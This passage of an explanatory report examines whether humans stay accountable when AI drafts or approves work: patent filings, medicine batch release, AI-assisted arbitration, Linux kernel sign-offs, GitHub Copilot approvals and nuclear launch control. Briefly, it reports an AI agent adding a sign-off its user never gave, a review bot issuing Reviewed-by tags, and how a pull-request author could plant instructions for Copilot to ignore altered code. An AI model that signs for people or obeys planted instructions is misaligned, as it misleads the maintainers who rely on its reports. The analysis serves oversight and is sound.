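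Skadden's *USPTO Provides Guidance on Using AI-Based Tools* (2024) explains that the signer must also review and verify the paper before she signs it, and that simply relying on an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry. Suppose an examiner has rejected a claim for a bicycle brake because an older Japanese patent seems to describe the same thing. A program drafts a reply arguing that the Japanese brake has no return spring, and cites two court decisions. The attorney should check the Japanese patent for a spring and read the decisions. If she corrects only the grammar and types her name, her signature is genuine, but she has falsely certified that she made a reasonable inquiry. The certification would be false even if the program had made no mistakes.

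The USPTO can strike such a paper, give it less weight, end the proceedings or refer the attorney for discipline. A knowingly false statement can also be a crime. In November 2025 the office replaced its separate guidance on inventions made with AI. The new guidance covers who can be an inventor (still only a natural person) and does not change the rules on signing papers.

### A batch of tablets, from test data to certificate

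In the European Union, a manufacturer may not sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. The Qualified Person is a named professional, often a pharmacist or chemist, with a relevant university education and practical experience in testing medicines. A program cannot meet these conditions, although the requirement dates from the 1970s and was not written with AI in mind. By certifying a batch, the Qualified Person states that the manufacturer made and checked it according to the law, good manufacturing practice and the product's marketing authorisation, the licence that specifies the medicine's contents and how it must be made.

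Suppose a factory makes 300,000 blood pressure tablets, each meant to contain 10 milligrams of the active ingredient. Sensors record the mixing time and drying temperature. A laboratory tests a sample and finds an average of 9.9 milligrams, which is within the permitted range. A camera with an image-recognition model rejects 1,200 chipped tablets. The temperature log shows one fault, when the dryer ran four degrees too hot for eleven minutes. A quality specialist investigates whether the heat could have damaged the ingredient, finds no unusual impurities and writes a report. A language model collects these records and drafts a summary for the Qualified Person.

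She does not have to repeat the tests or read every temperature reading. Annex 16 to the EU's guide on good manufacturing practice lets her rely on colleagues and on the factory's quality system, as long as she has continuing grounds to trust them. But she has to know about the dryer, so she reads the specialist's report and asks whether the impurity test can detect the substance that forms when this ingredient overheats. The laboratory confirms that it can, and she certifies the batch in a register that inspectors may examine. Only then may the warehouse software change the batch's status from quarantined to released. This step carries out her decision, and AI could perform it.

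The factory may keep the register electronically. Annex 11, on computerised systems, requires the system to let only Qualified Persons certify batches and to record who certified each batch, using an electronic signature.

The guide does not yet have a section on AI, but a proposed one, Annex 22, went out for consultation in July 2025. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft advised against using generative AI and large language models in critical manufacturing applications. Subject to conditions, it would accept models that no longer change after training and always give the same output for the same input. The software company Scilife calls some of these conditions, including independent test data and confidence thresholds, unusually specific for such a document. The tablet camera could probably meet them if the factory tested it on images not used to train it. The language model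 is a harder case because its summary is probably critical. If the model left out the dryer and the Qualified Person relied on the summary, damaged tablets could reach patients.

Manufacturers wanted more freedom, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation preferred rules based on the risk of each use to a ban on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on the question in the summer of 2026 and is reconsidering the restriction. By February, EMA (2026) had counted about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but in October IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the text as a consultation draft. Even a permissive final text would affect only the work before the certificate, because the requirement for a Qualified Person comes from an EU directive,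 which an annex to a guide cannot change.

The tablets stay in the warehouse until a Qualified Person certifies them. If she certifies them without doing her job, national authorities can suspend her, and the company may have to recall the batch or may lose its manufacturing licence.

In the United States, a manufacturer's quality unit, rather than a Qualified Person, approves or rejects each batch. The regulation 21 CFR Part 11 governs the unit's electronic signatures. Each signature must be unique to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it or take it over. The company must verify the person's identity before assigning the signature. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. A shared "Quality Team" login would not meet these requirements, and neither would a signature assigned to an AI agent, since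 an agent is not an individual.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on its manufacturing rules, not Part 11, to govern how carefully the quality unit reviews a batch, and it has begun to apply those rules to AI. According to Scilife, an FDA warning letter in April 2026 included a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing.

### The AI arbitrator and its human signatory

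Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. The parties agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, called an award, and courts enforce it without much review of whether it is correct. A party that loses because the arbitrator misread the contract usually has to accept the result, so it is important that the arbitrator actually reads the contract.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, introduced an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. The AAA initially limited it to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can resolve from documents alone (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It has since extended the tool to commercial cases (AAA, *AI Arbitrator*). Both parties must agree to use it.

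Suppose a builder claims $60,000 for extra concrete, the building's owner refuses to pay, and the dispute goes to arbitration under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). Each party uploads its arguments and evidence, then checks the AI system's summaries of them. The system selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster, and either party may object to the choice. The arbitrator edits the system's summaries of the key issues and can comment on its analysis of them. The system then drafts an award with reasons. The rules let the arbitrator "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of the draft before signing and issuing it.

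*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), makes the human arbitrator responsible for correcting errors and describes every award as hers. The AAA's rules are less clear about who decides, because under them the parties consent to the AI Arbitrator making "a preliminary decision". That decision is in effect a recommendation, but an unusually complete one. Without a draft, the arbitrator has to work out for herself whether, for example, an owner owes $60,000, $35,000 or nothing. If the AI's draft awards $41,200 and explains why, she may ask only whether that seems reasonable.

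She also has to work quickly, because the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The AAA puts the time saved at 20 to 25% and the cost saved at 35% or more, presumably in part because arbitrators spend fewer hours on each case. Saving time is harmless if the program spares her from typing out a chronology, but not if she no longer looks at the concrete supplier's invoices. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA's guidance requires independent human judgment and the checking of outputs against trusted sources. But Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* complains that the AAA has published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

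A party who suspected that the arbitrator had signed the draft unread would struggle to prove it. The parties never see the draft or the system's analysis of the issues, so they cannot tell what she changed. They also agree not to call her as a witness, and the AAA may withhold case documents it considers privileged or confidential. Arbitrators have good reasons to keep their deliberations private, since losing parties would otherwise question them about every award. But when an arbitrator starts from a machine's draft, her changes are some of the best evidence that she thought about the case.

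### When a party says that AI decided

The most prominent American challenge of this kind concerned a January 2025 award. A sole arbitrator ruled in favour of Valve, which runs the Steam store for computer games, and against a customer named LaPaglia. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had handed over his role to AI. The case did not involve the AAA's tool. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. The petition alleged that he had said he had used ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanted to finish the award before a trip.

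The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) recounts that the petition also listed statements nobody had put in evidence, including one that Roblox, a children's game, had done well with horror elements. A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyers had asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI had probably written it.

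This was weak evidence, because people also add stray facts from memory and write clumsy paragraphs, and chatbots can't reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote a text. Valve could also point out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for a brief full of citations fabricated by AI, and that the petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

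LaPaglia's legal argument was better than his evidence. His agreement with Valve called for "a neutral arbitrator" who would give a written decision with reasons, and he compared his case to one in which a court had set aside an award because an unqualified impostor sat on the panel. Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case in December 2025 because the amount in dispute did not exceed $75,000, as it had to for a federal court to hear the case, so she did not rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI or would have been allowed to.

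Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had improperly delegated decision-making authority to AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026).

### California's new law on lawyers and arbitrators

California's Senate Bill 574 covers arbitrators as well as lawyers. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, the same day as the No Robo Bosses Act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. If AI had supplied the sentence about Roblox, using it without telling the parties would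 probably break the second rule.

It is uncertain whether the AAA's tool can still operate in California. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations* (2026), written about an earlier draft, concluded that California-based arbitrations could not use it. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* also said the proposal would make the tool "virtually unusable". The final law keeps the ban on delegation that the Daily Journal quoted and makes no exception for parties who consent. A system that analyses the issues and writes a preliminary decision seems to perform at least part of the decision-making process.

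The AAA could reply that the law forbids delegation by the arbitrator, whereas here the parties and the AAA assign the drafting to the system before the human arbitrator is involved, and she keeps the whole decision. That argument fits an arbitrator who works through the file and treats the draft as a suggestion. It fits poorly if she signs whatever draft she receives, and the legislature is very unlikely to have meant to protect an arbitrator who does that. A court may therefore have to examine how the arbitrator used the draft, much as the Court of Justice examined how banks used SCHUFA's scores.

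The new section on arbitrators contains no penalty. A losing party would presumably ask a court to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded her powers, and would then struggle, as LaPaglia did, to prove what the arbitrator had done.

Lawyers are easier to hold to account because their work is public. Like a patent attorney, a lawyer who signs a court paper in California already certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry. Under SB 574, a responsible attorney must personally verify every citation in a court filing, and judges can sanction breaches. An opponent who finds an invented case must give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper before filing a motion for sanctions, but the judge may act without a motion. Lawyers must also tell the court that they used generative AI, which the USPTO does not generally require.

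Earlier versions of the bill required a lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The final version omits "read", so a lawyer could argue that she need only confirm that the case exists and contains the words she quotes. A case can pass that check without supporting her argument, although her general duty of inquiry should lead her to notice this.

### Identity and judgment

A signature can show who signed a document and suggest that the signer considered the contents and reached a conclusion. Electronic signature rules mostly concern identity. Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification, only a natural person can create an electronic signature, while a company uses an electronic seal. An advanced signature must identify the signer, reveal any later change to the document, and depend on something the signer can keep under her sole control. If it also meets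 stricter technical requirements, it becomes a qualified signature and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

A digital signature based on a pair of keys is a common way to meet these requirements. Software computes a short fingerprint of the document and uses the signer's private key to produce a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code belongs to that document and came from that private key. If someone later changes the average dose in a signed batch record from 9.9 to 10.0 milligrams, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. But the check succeeds even if the signer never opened the document, because the calculation uses only the document and the keys.

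Two Qualified Persons at the tablet factory might each certify a batch in which the dryer overheated, one after spending forty minutes on the report and phoning the laboratory, and the other by entering her password as soon as the request appears. Both entries in the register would show an authorised name, a date and a valid signature. An American manufacturer's system would also add the word "approval" to both, whether or not the signer had read anything, because Part 11 requires a record to state what the signature means.

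Stronger authentication would not solve this problem. A fingerprint reader would show that the second Qualified Person was present, and a hardware key would make her signature harder to steal, but neither would show that she knew about the dryer. Even proof of identity depends on her keeping her password to herself. If she gives it to an AI agent so that it can clear the queue overnight, the register will list her as the signer for batches she never saw. She and her employer would be breaking the rules, but the signatures would still pass the technical check.

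Evidence of judgment has to come from elsewhere. The system could record which documents she opened and for how long, or refuse her signature until she had opened the report on the dryer. But she could open a document without reading it. Her notes and her questions to the laboratory are better evidence. An inspector can also ask her why she accepted the batch, which she will find hard to answer if she has never heard of the fault.

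Under the AAA's rules, the parties cannot call the arbitrator to testify, so they cannot ask her the equivalent question. Keeping the AI system's draft with the signed award and letting a judge compare the two in private would partly make up for this. If the arbitrator had recalculated the price of the concrete and cut the award by $6,000, the judge could see that she had worked on the case. An unchanged draft would be harder to interpret, since she might have checked every invoice and found it correct.

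## Software changes: the Linux sign-off rule and GitHub's AI approvals

Software projects also have rules about who may sign and approve changes to code. A patch is a set of changes to a program, showing which lines to remove and which to add. On GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, a developer usually submits her changes as a pull request, which asks the project to merge them into its main version. In a code review, another developer reads the changes, looks for mistakes and comments on them. If the project also requires an approval, comments are not enough, and GitHub will not merge the pull request until a reviewer with the right to approve it has done so.

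AI can write and review patches, but the Linux project forbids it to sign them. GitHub did not let its AI reviewer approve changes until September 2026, and now lets customers decide whether to allow it.

### What a Linux sign-off certifies

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and every Android phone. Contributors email patches to public mailing lists, and maintainers, the developers in charge of particular parts of the kernel, decide which to accept. Each patch needs a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives the contributor's name and email address.

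A contributor who adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a Linux patch certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The project adopted this short statement in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. The contributor certifies at least one of three things: that she wrote some or all of the patch and has the right to submit it under the kernel's licence, that it builds on work whose licence allows this, or that she received it from someone who certified the same. A maintainer who passes the patch on adds a sign-off too, so the record shows everyone who handled it. The DCO concerns where code came from, not whether it works, so a contributor can truthfully sign off a patch that crashes the computer.

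The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). If a company later claims that it owns the code, the project needs a person who can explain where the code came from. The human submitter must therefore review all AI-generated code, ensure it meets licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. This duty to review goes beyond what the DCO itself requires.

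She may find the licensing duty impossible. Suppose an AI assistant writes forty lines of code for a network card, and twelve of them closely match a manufacturer's private code that was in the model's training data. She can test whether the lines work but has no practical way to discover the match. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported in 2025 that many developers were worried about copyright claims over such code, which courts may take years to settle. Her sign-off gives the project someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make copying less likely.

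The rule still lets AI do much of the work. An assistant that finds a bug may reproduce it, write and test a fix, and draft the description, but it "must never send anything itself". In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, published an experimental series of patches that speeds up file reading. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that an AI coding tool produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text under Torvalds' direction. The sign-off rule allows this as long as he reviews the code and takes responsibility for it.

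### From the 2025 discussions to the present rule

In July 2025, *docs: submitting-patches* (Gilbert, 2025) proposed a "Generated-by" line for patches that a machine had largely written. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, had tried "Co-developed-by", the label for human co-authors, and other developers suggested "Assisted-by" instead.

The Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about thirty developers, discussed the question in Tokyo later that year. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the participants agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write these points down but not to enforce them.

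Levin posted a draft, *README: add AI Coding Assistants section*, in December. In the replies, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, asked him to move the text to a separate file and said he would apply it if nobody objected. Corbet later reported that nobody had. Torvalds merged the file on 10 February 2026 for Linux 7.0, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

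The new document asked contributors to add an Assisted-by tag naming the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis programs, for example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". The tag recorded that a contributor had help, but it did not certify or approve anything. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) complained in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that model names gave their makers free advertising, and the project shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, did not mind the wording but wanted to keep the tag because he reviewed AI-assisted patches differently.

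Few contributors used the tag. During the development of Linux 7.3, only 1,884 of 18,533 changes carried it, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one counts changes and the other counts people, but a lot of AI use clearly went untagged. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

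The 2026 summit agreed on 8 October to drop the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman had come to support this too. The document no longer includes the tag but still bans AI sign-offs. Separately, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to be open about their tools when they describe a patch.

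Other projects have different rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the operating system NetBSD requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds such code. Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list AI as a co-author, according to an LWN report quoted on the kernel mailing list.

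### May AI give a Reviewed-by tag?

A "Reviewed-by" line names someone who has examined a patch and considers it fit for the kernel. The document on AI assistants bans them only from adding sign-offs and doesn't mention this tag. In May 2026 Sashiko, an AI system that reviews patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists, gave a "Reviewed-by" tag.

In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) told the bot that it "CANNOT MAKE a Reviewer's statement of oversight". Guenter Roeck, another developer, asked where that rule was written. Kozlowski pointed to the definition of the tag, which begins "I state that" and describes a statement of opinion. He argued that a tool can neither make a statement nor hold an opinion. Roeck replied that this was only Kozlowski's reading, and that he would ignore the objection until he saw an official policy.

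Corbet, who wrote the disputed text, explained in *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026) that he had been thinking of human reviewers, but that hardly anyone was considering automated ones at the time, so the wording didn't settle the question. He thought extending it to bots was a stretch and suggested a new tag, "Scanned-by". In another reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) wrote that AI agents must not use Reviewed-by, which he called a "person-trailer". Reviewed-by is therefore probably reserved for people, but by common understanding rather than an explicit rule.

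This matters most in parts of the kernel where maintainers require a Reviewed-by tag before they accept a patch. An AI's tag could help a patch meet that requirement, although Corbet doubted those maintainers would count it. Laurent Pinchart, who runs the software company Ideas on Board, also thought kernel developers should tolerate weak reviews from beginners because beginners improve, whereas a bot doesn't learn from the replies it receives.

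The developers also disagreed about how good Sashiko's reviews were. Kozlowski estimated that 80 to 90% of its findings were false alarms, while Roeck estimated that 80 to 90% were real bugs. Both estimates were impressions, perhaps based on different parts of the kernel. According to Sashiko's own published figure, cited in a post on bubbles.town, it finds 53.6% of a set of bugs that had passed human review and needed fixing later. That is impressive, but the set excludes every bug that human reviewers caught, so the figure cannot show that Sashiko is the better reviewer. It also doesn't measure false alarms.

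In *Citation Needed* (2026), an outline for a talk, Google engineer Tabba accepts that Sashiko finds real bugs but warns that it also invents some in difficult parts of the kernel, which maintainers then spend time disproving. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), kernel developers now run several models on each patch to filter out invented findings. A false alarm takes up a maintainer's afternoon, but if an AI system could approve patches, the more serious error would be a bug it missed.

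### How far can the project enforce its rules?

A sign-off is a line of ordinary text, so a program can type one in a person's name. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes a test in which an AI agent added a Signed-off-by line to a patch that the user had not signed off on. Levin proposed adding a file, AGENTS.md, that directs such agents to the kernel's rules. Both agents he tested with the file in place followed the rules, but the test was small, and the file cannot stop a user from telling her agent to sign anyway.

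Maintainers can't see whether a contributor typed the sign-off line herself or read the code above it, but they can question her. The guidelines on generated content require contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. An inspector can similarly test a Qualified Person by asking about the overheated dryer. Questioning is less reliable by email, because the contributor can paste the question into the AI tool and send back its answer.

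Torvalds argued in January that documentation would not stop careless AI patches, because the people who send them do not label them. In October, Pinchart defended mandatory disclosure, arguing that a rule tells contributors what the project expects even if some of them cheat. His argument is stronger for the sign-off than it was for the disclosure tag, because leaving out the tag usually left no trace. A contributor who lets a program sign for her still puts her own name on the patch, and maintainers will ask her about it when something breaks.

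### When Copilot's approval counts

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that can write code and review pull requests. A review usually takes less than 30 seconds. According to GitHub's manual in August 2025, Copilot "always" left a comment and never an approval. Its reviews did not count towards required approvals and could not block a merge.

Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count in the same way as a colleague's. The feature is a public preview, so GitHub may still change it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that it is off by default and that administrators control it at three levels:

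- For an enterprise, which may contain several organisations, they can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide.
- For an organisation, they can turn approvals on or off for all its projects, enable them for chosen projects, or leave the decision to each project's administrators.
- For a single project's code, called a repository, they can turn approvals on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A file path is a file's location, such as the folder that holds the user manual.

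If the developer adds changes after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, and she has to request another review. Otherwise she could get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one.

Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even where administrators have left approvals off. The assessment is a recommendation and does not count towards the approval requirement, but a colleague in a hurry may accept it without checking.

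### Why the person who asked for the code cannot supply the approval

A developer can also describe a task and have Copilot create the pull request. If the project requires approvals, she may approve the pull request, but GitHub does not count her approval, so someone else must approve it.

She chose the task and worded the instructions, even though Copilot wrote the code. If she misunderstood what customers need, she will probably judge the code by the same misunderstanding. Without the rule, a dishonest employee, or someone who stole an employee's password, could also tell Copilot to write a harmful change and then approve it without a second person reviewing it.

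AI approvals could undo this protection. GitHub's announcement and its manual on Copilot reviews leave open whether Copilot may approve a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it may, a developer could ask Copilot for a change, have Copilot approve it, and merge it without involving a second person.

A pull request's author can also influence Copilot's review. Projects can give Copilot written review instructions, and according to GitHub's manual, Copilot reads them from the version containing the author's changes. The author could therefore alter the payment code and, in the same pull request, add a line telling Copilot to ignore that code. It is unclear whether Copilot would obey, but a human approver would not normally take instructions from the author. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a feature that lets administrators guard against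 this by requiring a named team's approval for chosen files, including the instruction files.

### One pull request under three settings

A company makes booking software for dentists. Patients must give 24 hours' notice to cancel without a fee, and one of the company's developers changes this to 48. Her pull request alters one line of code and one sentence on a help page, and the project requires one approval. Copilot reviews it and finds no mistakes. But one chain of practices has a contract that promises its patients 24 hours, and the only person who remembers this is a colleague who is away until Monday.

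**When the AI can only comment**, Copilot posts a favourable assessment within a minute, and the pull request waits for the colleague. On Monday he reads it, remembers the contract and asks for an exception for that chain. This setting helps the company because a second person may know things that aren't in the code. But the change has to wait for him, and the company gains nothing if he rubber-stamps the assessment.

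**AI approval for documentation files.** The pull request also changes code, so Copilot's approval should not be enough and the colleague still has to look. If the developer splits it in two, Copilot can approve the help page immediately, and patients will read about a 48-hour rule that the software does not yet apply. The argument for the setting is that such mistakes are usually easy to correct, and colleagues can spend the time they save on reviewing code. The administrator has to choose the file paths carefully, because many projects write their documentation in ".md" files, and Copilot's review instructions are also in ".md" files. If the administrator allows all of them, Copilot can approve changes to its own instructions.

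If the company allows AI approval everywhere, Copilot approves the change and the developer merges it on Friday afternoon. Some patients with a right to 24 hours' notice are charged a fee over the weekend. The setting makes more sense for a programmer who works alone, since the alternative may be no review at all, or for a team that can detect a fault and restore the previous version within minutes. Sashiko's figure also suggests that AI can catch bugs that colleagues miss. A company that wants both human and AI review could require two approvals, so that Copilot's alone is not enough. The setting is hardest to defend where a mistake is irreversible, as when a change deletes patients' records. It also calls for particular caution at AI companies, where the code under review may control other AI systems.

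GitHub's announcement gives no figures on how often Copilot approves faulty changes, and the feature is too new for much independent evidence. But Copilot's assessments already appear in every review, so a company can collect its own evidence before it turns approvals on. For three months, it could record the assessments and ask colleagues to decide on each change before seeing Copilot's assessment. It could then count how many of the changes that Copilot assessed as ready were rejected by a colleague or later needed repair.

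## Nuclear weapons: keeping the decision to use them with people

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas developers can restore the previous version of booking software if Copilot approves a faulty change. Several nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if AI does other work in their nuclear forces. Their statements differ in how much of the process they cover, and none provides a practical way to enforce it.

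### From warning to launch

The American procedure for responding to a missile attack is the best known. Satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines and can detect a launch within about a minute. Ground radars detect the missiles later, once they rise above the horizon. The two kinds of sensor work differently, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. AI can help distinguish rocket exhaust from forest fires and reflected sunlight.

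Officers then assess the warning. At NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, they have a few minutes to say how confident they are that an attack is real. AI might compare the missiles' tracks with earlier launches and predict where they will land. In the grant example's terms, this is still examination.

If the officers take the warning seriously, the president joins a conference call with military commanders, who describe his options. Planners prepare these in advance, and an aide who stays near the president carries a summary in a briefcase. AI could estimate the casualties from each option. It could also rank the options, which would amount to recommending one.

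In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, without needing the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. Of all the steps in the process, this decision is the one states most clearly reserve for a person. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take fifteen minutes or less. After detection, assessment and briefing, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

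To order a launch, the president proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. A command centre then sends an encrypted message to the launch crews, who check it against their own codes. In an underground launch centre, two officers turn their keys together. Software can carry the message, but American policy calls for people to act at this stage too.

The president can also order a strike when nobody has attacked. The process then begins with the options, and he may have days to consider them.

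### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France made their commitments in 2022. In its Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain's defence ministry said the country's nuclear weapons would remain under human political control however it used AI.

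The three governments also submitted a joint paper to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In it, they pledged to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes these words but attributes them only to France and Britain.

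"Informing" extends the commitment to work done before the decision, such as assessing a warning, and "executing" extends it to the launch crews. But each government is left to judge which actions are "critical". These are statements of policy, not treaties, and a later government can change them.

China joined the United States in a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (*On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included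 the same point.

A readout is a government's account of a meeting. The two presidents did not sign an agreement on this, set up inspections or define "human control". Their statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a state could let a program do the whole assessment of a warning and still comply.

A month later, in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons. They also include the validation of messages from those in command, which launch crews need to tell a real order from a forged one.

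Section 1638 is part of an enacted law, but its force is limited. Its title, as listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), is "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence". Congress uses a "sense of Congress" to express an opinion. The section also contains a statement of policy, which is somewhat stronger, but it uses the word "should" and attaches no penalty or ban on spending. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, presents it as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control, which describes its aim better than its legal effect. Encode also says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

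The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill that Congress did not pass, would have barred the government from spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. This would have done more than a statement of policy, because a spending ban binds officials.

In resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution covers more than the Biden–Xi sentence because it applies to the whole system through which leaders receive information and send orders.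 General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, despite the word "demands".

A United Nations resolution on AI and nuclear weapons received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states opposed it or abstained. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The gap suggests that many governments were willing to discuss military AI but hesitated over nuclear weapons.

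India also has nuclear weapons, and its delegate told a General Assembly committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans," according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. He called this a principle that India espouses, and offered to turn some of India's other nuclear commitments, such as its policy of no first use, into multilateral legal arrangements.

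### The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing

Xi raised human control again when he visited Washington in September 2026, but he was speaking about AI in general. *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". President Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is". According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China said in its summary of the talks that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

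Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, do not mention nuclear weapons. The understanding presumably covers a nuclear strike, since that would ordinarily count as a major military operation.

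Bessent's wording is weaker than the sentence from Lima in one respect. A person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it, for example by only loading the target data. Similarly, a clinician in Georgia can participate in a review without approving the refusal. Bessent was also describing the agreement in an interview, and a spoken summary is a poor basis for establishing exactly what two governments have accepted.

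In a joint declaration on 19 November, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue could take up AI in command systems, though the nuclear pledges that the newspaper quotes do not mention it.

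### What "human control" leaves open

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust.

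Petrov had no power to launch anything. He was assessing a warning for his superiors, so a state that replaced him with a program would still keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Its leader would still decide, but would receive the program's conclusion instead of Petrov's. The replacement would probably break the commitment under the 2022 wording, because judging whether an attack is real is surely critical to informing the decision.

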